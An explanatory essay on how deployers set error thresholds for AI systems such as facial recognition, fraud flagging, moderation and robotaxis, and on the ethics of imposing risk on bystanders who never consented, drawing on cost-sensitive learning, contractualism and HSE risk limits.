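# Who sets the acceptable error rate when AI harms fall on people who did not choose the system

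## Errors, thresholds and the people who bear the mistakes

The acceptable error rate of an AI system is the frequency of mistakes that someone with authority over it will tolerate. Software now picks faces out of crowds, flags suspicious benefit claims, takes down posts and drives cars, and it makes mistakes in each of these jobs. Nobody knows how to eliminate them, so someone has to set the limit, whether on purpose or by neglect.

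Doctors and engineers have long dealt with the question of who sets an acceptable error rate. It is harder when the mistakes affect bystanders, people who neither chose to use the system nor had a real say in its deployment. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system into use and decides how it runs, such as a police force, a benefits agency, a platform or a robotaxi company.

The bystanders in facial recognition are passers-by. Police point a camera at a shopping street, software compares every face with a watchlist, and an officer may stop someone whose only link to a crime is a resemblance. In fraud flagging, benefit claimants and bank customers may lose payments or access to an account while someone investigates a flagged file. They chose to apply for the benefit or open the account, but they did not choose the model that scores them.

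Content moderation can harm bystanders both when a platform acts and when it doesn't. A platform may wrongly report a person to the authorities, or its software may leave up a post that harms somebody who has never used the platform. With driverless cars, the bystanders are the pedestrians and cyclists who share the street.

### Counting the mistakes

In most of these systems, a model gives each case a score, and the system acts if the score is above a set value, the threshold. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the official guidance for police in England and Wales, defines the threshold for live facial recognition as the configurable point at which a comparison of two images produces an alert. Other systems may freeze a payment, remove a post or apply the brakes.

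A false positive is a case the system wrongly acts on, such as an innocent passer-by whom the software matches to a wanted person. A false negative is a case the system should have acted on but did not, such as a wanted person who walks past the camera without triggering an alert.

People often confuse two measures of how often the system acts wrongly. The false positive rate is the share of people or items wrongly flagged, out of all those that should not have been flagged. Precision is the share of the system's flags that are correct. Both calculations include the people wrongly flagged, but their denominators differ, so the system can look accurate by one measure and unreliable by the other.

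Suppose a million people walk past a police camera and 100 of them are on the watchlist. The system flags 95 of the 100. Its false positive rate is only 0.1%, but it still wrongly flags about 1,000 of the other 999,900 people. The police therefore receive about 1,095 alerts, of which 95 are correct. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is just under 9%, so an officer who responds to an alert will face the wrong person about ten times out of eleven.

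The reason is the base rate, meaning how common the target is in the crowd. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, gives the general formula. Write π for the base rate, s for the share of true targets that the system flags, and q for the false positive rate. Then:

precision = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

For a flag to be right at least half the time, s/q must be at least (1 − π)/π. In the invented crowd, where one person in 10,000 is wanted, the system would have to flag wanted people at at least 9,999 times the rate it flags everyone else. The camera above is very selective, but its ratio of 950 is still far too low.

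Pollanen studies the scoring of defendants awaiting trial in the United States, where between 2% and 5% of those released are typically rearrested for a violent felony. At a base rate of 3%, a tool needs a ratio of about 32 for half of its "high risk" flags to be right. Pollanen puts the ratio of current tools between roughly 2 and 6. With a ratio of 4, about one flag in nine would be correct. Pollanen also proves that rescaling the scores cannot close this gap, because it keeps the cases in the same order and adds no new information about them.

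A false positive rate can also be much higher than intuition suggests. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that checks 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited and payments made. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching a suspicious pattern on any one of them. The chance of matching 15 attributes named in advance is about 3 in 10^35. But the system may flag anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, and the chance of that is 0.0226%. In a city of a million innocent people, it would flag about 226. The calculation assumes that the attributes are independent, which real ones seldom are.

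Even when the target of a search is very rare, most flags will be right if the false positive rate is low enough. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live system in 2024–25 were true. It puts the false positive rate at 0.0003%, which is consistent with ten false alerts among about three million scanned faces. Neither the base rate nor the false positive rate is therefore enough on its own to show whether most flags will be right.

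Any quoted error rate needs a stated denominator. The College of Policing divides false alerts by everyone who passes the camera, including wanted people. Including them hardly changes the result when only 100 people in a million are wanted. When the target is common, people can disagree about a tool because they use different denominators, as they did over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict rearrest. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) discusses the figures from Broward County, Florida, where 44.9% of black defendants who were not rearrested had received a higher-risk label, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who were not rearrested. The ProPublica journalists who reported this called the tool biased. Its makers replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for either group.

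Both statements were accurate. When one threshold applies to everybody and a score means the same thing for each group, the group with the higher base rate will have the higher false positive rate. Long concludes that this difference is not in itself a sign of unfairness, and that we should ask whether the threshold gives proper weight to the harm each mistake does. His argument requires scores that mean the same thing across groups. It also leaves open whether the records behind the scores are sound, since rearrest depends on where police look as well as on who offends.

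### Moving the threshold

A deployer with a given model can reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. Raising the threshold never flags anyone new, so false positives fall or stay level while false negatives rise or stay level. Lowering it does the reverse. The table continues the example of the million passers-by, with invented figures for three threshold settings on the same camera.

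| Threshold | Wanted people flagged (of 100) | Wanted people missed | Others flagged (of 999,900) | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| Middle | 80 | 20 | 100 | 0.01% | 44% |
| High | 60 | 40 | 10 | 0.001% | 86% |

Going from the high setting to the middle one finds 20 more wanted people and flags 90 more innocent ones, or 4.5 for each additional wanted person found. Going from the middle setting to the low one finds another 15 wanted people but flags another 900 innocent ones, or 60 for each. A police force that runs the camera at the low setting has in effect accepted that ratio, even if nobody there calculated it. A better model would improve the results at every setting, but someone would still have to choose between the settings.

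Picking the setting that makes the fewest mistakes overall still involves a choice about how much each kind of mistake matters. Accuracy, the share of all cases that a system gets right, ranks settings this way. In the example, a camera that never raised an alert would make 100 mistakes in a million and score 99.99%, higher than both the low and the middle settings. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that ranking systems by accuracy amounts to assuming that every mistake is equally bad. In criminal sentencing, they point out, that would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences held in 2024, and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, with more than half of the papers using it.

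### The rule that minimises cost

Choosing a threshold deliberately requires deciding how bad each kind of mistake is. C_FP is the cost of a false positive and C_FN is the cost of a false negative, and correct decisions are assumed to have zero cost. The standard reference, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), notes that a cost need not be money and can be wasted time or the severity of an illness.

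Let p be the probability that a case really is what the system is looking for. If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, it is wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

and, after rearrangement, when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the best threshold as the harm of a false positive divided by the combined harm of a false positive and a false negative. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false positive does 4 units of harm and a false negative does 1, it is 4/5, or 0.8. If someone has a 70% chance of being the wanted person, stopping them has an expected harm of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, while letting them walk on has an expected harm of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The police should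 therefore let them walk on, even though the match is more likely right than wrong. At 90%, the expected harms are 0.4 and 0.9, so stopping them is the better choice.

The threshold varies widely with the relative harm of the two kinds of mistake. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, cite the criminal law maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be punished. If the maxim means that punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is a probability of guilt of about 0.91. When missing a case is the worse mistake, the threshold falls below one half. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on medical tests, describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He treats a missed cancer as four times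 as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

The rule works on probabilities, but a real system's score is often not a probability. A similarity score of 0.6 between two faces does not mean a 60% chance that they belong to the same person. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a paper by a team at Facebook, therefore separates the cut-off on the score from the "implied threshold", the share of cases at the cut-off that turn out to be true. The rule applies to the implied threshold, and finding it requires data on the outcomes of such cases.

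The other caution is that, as Long notes, the expected-cost calculation is the most austere way to model the choice, but not the only one. Needless detention may violate a person's rights as well as do harm, and how to weigh the risk of a rights violation against the risk of harm is an open question. Mistakes also hurt families and neighbours. A decision-maker might also give extra weight to the worst outcomes or to the people who are already worst off. These are serious objections to treating 0.8 as the correct answer, but a deployer must still pick a threshold, and any choice implies a judgement about how bad the two mistakes are.

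### When the deployer pays only part of the cost

The man considering a biopsy would himself suffer the needless procedure or the untreated cancer if the test misled him, so he has good reason to weigh both mistakes carefully. When mistakes fall on bystanders, somebody else does the weighing. Bakalar and colleagues use spam filtering as an example. Wrongly blocking a post mainly harms the person who published it, while letting spam through harms readers. Publishers would therefore want almost no filtering, and readers would want much more.

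A deployer that minimises its own costs ignores the costs other people bear. In the earlier example, a false positive costs 4 and a false negative costs 1. If the deployer bears the whole cost of a false negative but only a tenth of the cost of a false positive, it loses some staff time and occasionally pays a settlement, while the person it stopped bears the rest. Its own C_FP is then 0.4, and its best threshold is 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. The best threshold counting everybody's costs is still 0.8. The deployer will therefore stop people whose probability lies between 0.29 and 0.8, even though those stops do more harm than good.

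Suppose there are 1,000 people in that range, each with a 0.5 probability of being wanted. If the police let them all go, they miss 500 wanted people, which causes 500 units of harm, all borne by the deployer. If they stop them all, they stop 500 innocent people, which causes 2,000 units of harm. The deployer bears only 200 of those units, and the people stopped by mistake bear the other 1,800. Stopping everyone therefore reduces the harm to the deployer by 300 but raises the total by 1,500, and this can happen without any ill will or error in the deployer's arithmetic. This gap between the threshold that is best for the deployer and the one that is best for everyone is the central problem in deciding who should set an acceptable error rate.

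The threshold depends only on how harmful a false positive is relative to a false negative, so a deployer that bore a tenth of the harm from each would still arrive at 0.8. A deployer that bears unequal shares will set its threshold too high or too low. If it bore all the harm from false positives but only a tenth of the harm from false negatives, its threshold would be 4/4.1, or about 0.98, and it would act too seldom. A platform might be in that position if it loses users whenever it removes a legitimate post but bears little of the harm from an abusive one. So might a robotaxi company whose passengers complain about needless braking, although a fatal crash can cost such a company so much that it may well bear a larger share of the harm from false negatives instead.

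Elkan's banking example shows how a calculation of error costs can leave out the bystander's own losses. He writes that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment even when it is most likely legitimate, because the bank is liable if it turns out to be fraud. He also assigns a cost to refusing a legitimate payment, because, he says, it annoys a customer. The bank therefore counts the customer's trouble only to the extent that the customer's annoyance affects the bank.

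Cofone and Strandburg treat this as a general feature of automated decisions. They regard agencies, and for some purposes private firms, as agents of the public whose incentives differ from the public's, because the harm from systematic error is "often externalized onto decision-subjects and society". They add that a decision-maker may work hardest on the mistakes that people notice. People notice when a released defendant offends, for example, but unnecessary detention is common and hardly seen. Their argument is legal and economic, and they do not measure these effects. They also caution that lopsided errors do not by themselves prove a system is bad. Refusing food stamps to a family that needs them is almost certainly worse than giving them to a family that does not, so a good system would lean towards granting them. They propose that a marked imbalance should put the burden on the decision-maker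 to justify it or disclose more.

The incentive in the threshold example can also affect how widely an organisation uses AI. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model of a firm whose AI systems expose it to security breaches. In the model, when outsiders bear part of the damage from a breach, the level of AI use that is best for the firm is never lower than the level that is best for society, and it can be higher. The model covers breaches rather than mistaken flags, but the mechanism is the same.

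The tenth in that example is an assumption. The share of the harm that a real deployer bears depends on courts, regulators, insurers and the press, and will differ between a police force and a car company. An organisation may also care about the people it harms beyond what it has to pay them.

### How a rate comes to be fixed

Sometimes an authority sets the threshold openly. American guidelines on breast cancer recommend preventive treatment when a woman's predicted risk over five years is above 0.017, and annual surveillance when it is below. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, looked for an explanation of this figure in the documentation and found none. Under the cost rule, a threshold of 0.017 implies that a missed cancer is about 58 times as bad as unneeded treatment. That may be sensible, and because the threshold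 is public, anyone can dispute it.

Often the threshold is a default setting. Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximise accuracy and so implicitly use a probability threshold of 0.5. Dominitz and Manski call this threshold a convention and argue that it is well justified if the two mistakes are equally harmful and the model is correctly specified, but generally not otherwise. If wrongly acting did four times as much harm as wrongly failing to act, a deployer that kept the default would act far too readily, without anyone in the organisation having decided that it should.

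Some organisations never consider what error rate is acceptable. Bakalar and colleagues write that many real systems arrive at their trade-offs through "heuristics, inertia, and—potentially—mistakes". Official language can also be vague. The College of Policing, in defining a threshold, calls for care in keeping the false alert rate to "an acceptable level" but gives no figure at that point.

A threshold that nobody discussed still implies a cost ratio, and Bakalar and colleagues show how to recover it. If a system acts once the probability reaches t, its deployer is treating a false negative as (1 − t)/t times as costly as a false positive. The deployer with a threshold of 0.29 treats a false negative as about two and a half times as costly, when under the full costs it would be a quarter as costly. The calculation requires the true outcomes of cases close to the threshold, and the deployer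 usually holds those records.

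## What it means not to have consented to a risk

If the people harmed by a system's mistakes had agreed to the risk, a deployer could answer most complaints about its threshold by citing that agreement. Deployers often cite something similar, such as a sign at a shop door or terms that users accepted. How much this justifies depends on the kind of consent it represents.

### Express, tacit, hypothetical and political consent

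Express consent is agreement given in words or by signature. It carries little weight unless the person understands the question and is free to refuse. According to Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, before testing risky technology on people, a company would have to tell them that they are part of an experiment, explain its nature and purpose, warn them of the foreseeable risks and give them a real chance to opt out.

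A pedestrian next to a robotaxi has not consented to the risk, and neither has a shopper whose face a camera scans at the door. A benefit claimant may have signed a form that mentions data checks, but anyone who refuses to sign goes without the money. A platform user did click "agree", but Millar and Heppner think that typical licence agreements fall short of informed consent. They give the example of researchers who altered the news feeds of 689,003 Facebook users to see whether emotions spread from one person to another. When critics objected, the researchers replied that users had consented by accepting the company's Data Use Policy before opening their accounts.

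Tacit consent is consent that we infer from what a person does. Someone who walks into a shop past a clear sign about face scanning has arguably agreed to a scan. The inference fails if the shopper didn't see the sign, or if the shop is the only pharmacy in town. Even a shopper who accepts the scan knows nothing about the threshold, and so hasn't accepted any particular chance of a wrongful stop. The pedestrian could withhold tacit consent only by staying off the street. The claimant has no other agency to apply to. The platform user can leave, but how much that user loses varies. A musician may lose her audience, while someone else may lose very little.

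Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if asked under fair conditions. The pedestrian might accept robotaxis that made the streets safer, the claimant fraud checks that came with a quick appeal, the shopper scanning that cut theft, and the platform user a filter that removed abuse. But none of them has agreed to anything, so appealing to hypothetical consent amounts to arguing that the arrangement is fair. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that philosophers have not found one rule for handling risk that everybody in such an imagined agreement would adopt, and a cautious person would refuse chances that a bolder one would take.

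Political consent is a decision by an elected body that also binds the people who disagree with it. It is the only kind of actual consent that could realistically cover everyone on a street. It can also cover benefit claimants, since legislatures create both benefits and the powers to check claims. It applies less to shoppers if the retailer alone chose the camera, or to platform users if the company wrote the rules. Even after a vote, people who backed a crackdown on fraud have not approved any false positive rate. Those most likely to be wrongly flagged may have been outvoted, or may have no vote. A public consultation would let them comment on the decision but usually not block it.

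### Bystanders by degree

Each of the four people falls somewhere between consenting and not consenting. The table compares how far each is from having a real choice.

| Person | Knows about the system | Cost of avoiding it | Possible gain from it | Say in how it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian near a robotaxi | Often, if the car is recognisable | Giving up the street | Safer roads | A vote, at most |
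| Shopper scanned at a door | Only if there is a sign and they read it | A short walk, or going without | Less theft, perhaps lower prices | Can complain or shop elsewhere |
| Benefit claimant | Seldom in any detail | Losing the income | A fund with less fraud | A vote, at most |
| Platform user | In general terms | Losing contacts or an audience | Less spam and abuse | Accepted the terms, can leave |

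The claimant has a closer relationship with the deployer than the pedestrian does, yet may have less choice. Whether someone signed up is therefore a poor test of who counts as a bystander, and it is often better to ask how much they would lose by avoiding the system.

Psychologists also treat voluntariness as a matter of degree. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) asked Americans to rate the risks of 30 activities and technologies from 1 (voluntary) to 7 (involuntary). Skiing averaged 1.57, electric power 4.24 and nuclear power 5.08. Motor vehicles averaged 3.04, but that rating covers both drivers, who have chosen the risk of a crash, and pedestrians, who mostly have not.

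### Evidence that people care about consent

In a much-cited 1969 article in *Science*, Chauncey Starr, an engineering dean at the University of California, Los Angeles, made an early attempt to measure how much voluntariness affects the risks people accept. Otway and Cohen (1975) describe his method in *Revealed Preferences*. Starr assumed that national accident records reveal how much risk a society will accept in return for a technology's benefits, and that these preferences last long enough to guide later decisions. He estimated the risk of death and the value of the benefit for several activities, then plotted one against the other, with separate curves for voluntary and involuntary activities. The voluntary curve was about 1,000 times higher, and Starr inferred that the public will accept voluntary risks greater than involuntary ones by roughly that factor.

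Otway and Cohen reanalyzed Starr's data and could not support a fixed ratio of 1,000 between voluntary and involuntary risk. Starr's involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He placed the point for natural hazards arbitrarily because he had assigned them no benefit. He valued electric power at about $1,000 per person, but Otway and Cohen got about $100 with another method. When they fitted new curves by computer, leaving out natural hazards, voluntary risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit and involuntary risk with roughly the sixth power, so the curves crossed and had no fixed ratio between them.

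The list of involuntary risks is odd, because most people who drive or fly have chosen to. The method also relies on accident records, which show what people have put up with. That may not be what they agreed to, and better data would not fix this problem. Neighbours who cannot stop a factory from polluting look the same in the statistics as neighbours who welcomed the factory. Starr was more careful than some of the people who cited him. In a 1970 letter from UCLA to the biologist Joshua Lederberg, he stressed that the analysis was approximate and exploratory, although he also called the distinction between voluntary and involuntary exposure a principal point of the paper.

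In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands directly about acceptable risk. Participants rated the risks or benefits of 30 activities, said how much safer each should be or how much riskier it could acceptably be, and scored each on nine characteristics, including voluntariness. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online in 2013, with usable responses from 75 participants, and report both the 1978 and 2013 results.

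In the original study, how risky an activity seemed had a correlation of only 0.08 with how involuntary it was, compared with 0.64 with dread. Voluntariness mattered mainly as part of a cluster, because involuntary risks also tended to be new, poorly understood and hard to control. That cluster, together with dread and perceived benefit, helped predict how much risk participants would accept.

Voluntariness had a larger role in the 2013 results. With the other eight characteristics held constant, each step towards "involuntary" added 10.2 points to perceived risk. On this scale, participants gave the least risky activity 10 points, and handguns averaged 77. The estimate is fragile because it comes from 30 activities and nine overlapping characteristics. In the same model, activities seemed riskier when people had more control over them, the opposite of what one would expect. Involuntary activities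 also seemed more beneficial. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest this may be because societies are more willing to impose a risk when the benefit is large.

People seem to care whether they chose a risk, but these studies cannot cleanly separate choice from familiarity and control, and they don't support a multiplier of 1,000. Some regulators still set stricter limits for the public than for workers who take on a risk with the job. Their reasons must be partly moral, since a survey can show that people object to something without showing that it is wrong.

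### A right not to be put at risk

The simplest moral argument against imposing a risk without consent starts from the premise that people have a right not to be injured by others. Its second premise is that this right also covers any act that might injure them. A robotaxi driving past a pedestrian might injure her, so by this argument the company violates her right if it runs the car without her consent.

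The added premise is the doubtful one. Hansson argues that so strict a right would make human society impossible, since anyone who drives in a town slightly raises the risk of death for everyone else there. Requiring actual consent doesn't help, because every exposed person would then have a veto, and neighbors could stop each other from driving or heating their houses with coal. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, raises a similar objection to the principles that some philosophers offer as alternatives to adding up harms. She finds that many of them add up harms under another name, and that the rest would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risky conduct.

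One proposed repair is that the right not to be put at risk lapses when the probability of harm is low enough. Hansson, borrowing from the philosopher Robert Nozick, replies that a tradition that counts the theft of a penny as a violation has no minimum size of harm, so it has no obvious basis for a minimum probability either. Whoever picks the cut-off must justify it on grounds outside the theory of rights. A cut-off applied to each encounter separately would also excuse almost any automated system. The chance that a robotaxi hits a particular pedestrian at a particular crossing is minute, but a large fleet passes pedestrians millions of times.

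Hansson keeps the right but allows other considerations to override it, and asks when they do. Steigleder says in *Risk and Rights* that many writers have noted how difficult this question is, but few have tried to answer it and none has offered more than a sketch.

### Exchanging risks fairly

Risk analysts usually consider a risk acceptable if the total benefit outweighs the total expected harm. Hansson challenges this with the example of a gas leak. The factory can send in its only qualified repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 10, so the calculation favours sending the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send him, because doing so would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

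The opposite extreme would be to forbid any risk to a person that does not bring her a greater benefit. That would stop all traffic, since it does her no good that strangers drive. Hansson gets from there to his own proposal by relaxing the rule and then tightening it:

- People may expose each other to the same risk if each of them gains from the arrangement. I may drive near you because you may drive near me.
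- They may also trade different risks. You live near a factory whose product I use, and I live near one whose product you use.
- The trade must be fair as well as beneficial. Otherwise one class could do all the dangerous work and end up barely better off than with no society at all, while another took most of the gains.

Hansson's final rule allows others to expose a person to a risk only within a shared system of risk-taking that is fair and leaves her better off. Under this rule, a pedestrian could have no complaint if robotaxis made walking safer and the company did not concentrate its testing in her neighbourhood. A fraud model that saved taxpayers money by wrongly stopping payments to the poorest claimants would probably fail. Those claimants might still be better off than in a country with no benefits, but the fairness condition rules out such an arrangement.

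Hansson calls the proposal preliminary, and it leaves a lot open, including what counts as "the system". A robotaxi company would like it to mean all road transport, with its enormous benefits, while a pedestrian might mean this company's fleet on this street. The rule also replaces consent with fairness, so no one has to ask the pedestrian, and someone else could judge what is fair. Under the rule, however, a deployer who shows that the risk is worthwhile overall must also justify exposing this particular person to it.

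In 1972 the legal scholar George Fletcher proposed a narrower test for accident law. Under it, people should be entitled to compensation for an injury when the risk that caused it was greater in degree and different in kind from the risks they imposed in return. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, but each also endangers people on the ground, who pose no comparable risk to them. The test concerns who should pay after an injury and does not forbid the risk.

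Fletcher's idea is useful for comparing AI systems with the people they replace. Many pedestrians also drive, so the risks of human driving are partly mutual. Even if an empty robotaxi is exactly as safe as a human driver, its risks are more one-sided, because a pedestrian poses almost no danger to the car and no physical danger to the company's managers. Facial recognition is more one-sided still, because it can lead a retailer to wrongly detain a shopper, who poses no similar risk to the retailer. Spam filtering comes closest to a mutual arrangement, at least among people who both post and read. Mutual risks can still be excessive, as when two equally reckless drivers impose equal risks on each other.

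### Before the event and after it

Contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, requires us to be able to justify an act to each person it affects. An act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, and an objection fails if every alternative would burden someone else much more. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) gives the example of killing one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort, which would be wrong because nobody may add the ten million small complaints together.

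Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, thinks contractualism is in some ways well placed to explain why we may reasonably accept a risk of harms that nobody could acceptably inflict on us directly. But he finds it hard to say what "directly" means, because the traditional moral distinction between intended and merely foreseen harms is difficult to defend. Deployers depend on that distinction. For example, a police force that sets a low threshold doesn't aim to stop innocent people, but it can estimate how many it will stop.

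Some contractualists weigh the complaints before the event and discount each person's possible harm by its probability, while others weigh them after the expected outcome and give the victim's harm its full weight. Endörfer takes a case from the philosopher Rahul Kumar in which the timing changes the verdict. Ten million people live under flight paths and gain nothing from air travel. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling aircraft parts, and one of them, an Amish farmer called Jeb, loses an arm.

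The expected number of injuries is ten. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody will be hurt is about 1 in 22,000. Suppose, with invented figures, that losing an arm is a burden of 100 and never being able to fly is a burden of 1. Before the event, Jeb's complaint is 100 × 1/1,000,000, or 0.0001. A would-be passenger's complaint against a ban is 1, so air travel is permissible. After the event, someone has a complaint of 100, so air travel is wrong. We can reach that verdict before the accident because we can already foresee that somebody will be in Jeb's position.

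Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging risks before the outcome is known. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with one paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the expected values are 8 and 9.99. The risky vaccine is therefore better for each child considered alone, and Frick concludes that it is right for all of them, even though about 1,000 will probably die. Whatever happens, the doctors can tell every family that they did what was best for their child.

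Nobody can give Jeb the justification that the doctors gave the families, because he doesn't fly and the best policy for him would have been to have no aircraft overhead. Judging before the event still permits air travel, but only because his risk is small compared with what passengers would lose without it. A pedestrian who never takes a robotaxi is in Jeb's position if the fleet adds to her danger. If the fleet replaces more dangerous drivers and makes her safer, the company can give her the same justification that the doctors gave.

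Rüger objects that Frick's approach makes too much depend on ignorance. A villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and will either shoot the one in the weak box, killing that person, or shoot at the other 25, disfiguring them with flying glass. Being disfigured rates 9.5 on the same scale of 0 to 10. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that we must save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected value of about 9.62 from the single shot and 9.52 from the 25 shots, so judging by each person's prospects before the event favours killing whoever is in the weak box. Rüger sees no reason why making the glass opaque should change what we ought to do.

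The objection matters in practice for facial recognition. If a police force knows that its software often confuses certain people with suspects, those people have strong individual complaints, but if it never checks, the risk looks small and evenly spread. In a related case, Frick accepts ignorance because finding out who will be harmed would be very expensive. That reason would not excuse a police force for skipping a cheap accuracy test.

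Judging after the event avoids rewarding ignorance, but it could forbid nearly everything societies do on a large scale. Endörfer sets the limit where a harm becomes foreseeable, at a probability of roughly 1/n for each member of a population of n. A small robotaxi trial might stay below that limit, while a national fleet with the same crash rate would exceed it. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, presents a dilemma in which counting actual outcomes makes most public policy hard to justify, but counting only expected outcomes makes it unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

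Several philosophers have proposed positions between judging a risk before the event and judging it by the harm that results. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count both the harms that occur and the risks that people have to live under. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting a complaint about an unlikely harm only when the outcome is a matter of objective chance, not when we merely don't know it. A false face match often depends on how closely two particular faces resemble each other, so on this view a deployer might get little discount. Kumar would allow air travel if airlines take due care and victims have a claim to compensation. Endörfer replies that judging before the event can justify compensating someone who has lost an arm only for the one-in-a-million chance of losing it.

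Regulators have to act before philosophers agree on whether to put the greatest good or individual rights first. That choice is part of what van de Poel (2025) calls moral uncertainty, and it remains even when the probabilities are known.

### Testing on people who never enrolled

Companies often put systems on the street before the risk is fully known, partly to find out how safe they are. Millar and Heppner argue that this resembles medical research without its ethical protections. We would think it grossly irresponsible, they say, to test a vaccine's safety by releasing it for widespread use. Yet companies test some robots and AI systems that also pose significant risks to physical or mental health in public, on people who don't know they are taking part. Millar and Heppner conclude that these people should have protection comparable to that of medical research subjects.

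Millar and Heppner's main example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car killed in Arizona in 2018 as she crossed a road. The software detected her but failed to classify her as a pedestrian, and the car did not brake. The distracted safety driver didn't brake in time either. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision detection and emergency braking, saying this would reduce erratic behaviour. Millar and Heppner argue that, in medical terms, Uber withheld the standard of care from its test subjects. The driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

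One proposal sets out three principles for public tests: informed consent, keeping proven safeguards in place, and thorough reporting of harmful events. Informed consent is the hardest to apply to bystanders. A company could brief its passengers and let them opt out, but it could not do the same for everyone who might cross the road. In medical research, an independent ethics board can waive individual consent for some low-risk studies that would otherwise be impracticable, but it must still review the risk. By analogy, pedestrians have a stronger claim to outside review than to a personal veto.

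Testing self-driving cars on public roads differs from letting learner drivers practise there, although nobody asks pedestrians to agree to either. A learner drives under established rules and joins a system of roughly mutual risks, while a company may repeat one software fault across a whole fleet. Millar and Heppner's other two principles do not depend on anyone's consent, and leaving the Volvo's automatic emergency braking on might have saved Herzberg. Millar and Heppner also suggest that an industry could agree on a level of harm at which testing must stop, but they do not specify it.

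## Acceptable risk, and the regimes that state a number

An acceptable risk is a level of remaining risk that some authority has judged tolerable, whether or not it states a number. Regulators in several older industries state a number for people who never chose the hazard, such as those who live beside a chemical plant or under a rocket's flight path. The general rules on AI contain no such number.

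An acceptable risk is one that an authority has weighed against some benefit and decided to allow. It can be much larger than a negligible risk, which is so small that people ignore it in daily life. Zero risk means that the harm cannot happen at all. Nobody can promise that of a moving car or a camera that compares faces, so a regulator who required it would in effect ban them.

British safety law also requires organisations to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An organisation must keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds. ALARP is a standard of effort, so the remaining risk may still be too high. *Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about robots that keep learning after they leave the designer. It uses the analogy of a playground builder, who cannot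 prevent every fall but can keep the heights low and the ground soft. The paper treats the remaining risk as acceptable only if it is limited, justified and open to reassessment.

### Britain's limits for workers and the public

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its general figures in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which sorts risks into three regions. HSE rules out unacceptable risks whatever their benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow them. Tolerable risks are those people put up with for the sake of a benefit, provided that the organisation keeps them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and reviews them periodically. For broadly acceptable risks, HSE does not usually ask for further action, although the duty to take reasonably practicable precautions remains.

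The figures apply only to the risk of death. The highest tolerable risk is 1 in 1,000 a year for workers. For the public, when others expose them to a hazard for society's benefit, it is 1 in 10,000 a year. Below 1 in a million a year, the risk is broadly acceptable for both groups. HSE compares that one-in-a-million figure with the average risk of death from all causes, which is about 1 in 100 a year when averaged over a lifetime.

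The public limit is therefore ten times as strict as the limit for workers, a much smaller gap than the factor of 1,000 that Starr inferred from accident statistics. HSE also combines two approaches that divide philosophers of risk. Its upper limit comes from equity, the idea that everybody has an unconditional right to some level of protection. Below that limit, HSE mostly compares costs with benefits.

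HSE took the upper limits from its earlier document on nuclear power stations. It issued the first version of that document in February 1988, on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. The limits reflect international agreements, and HSE derived them for the activities that are hardest to control. HSE says such boundaries result from much deliberation and negotiation.

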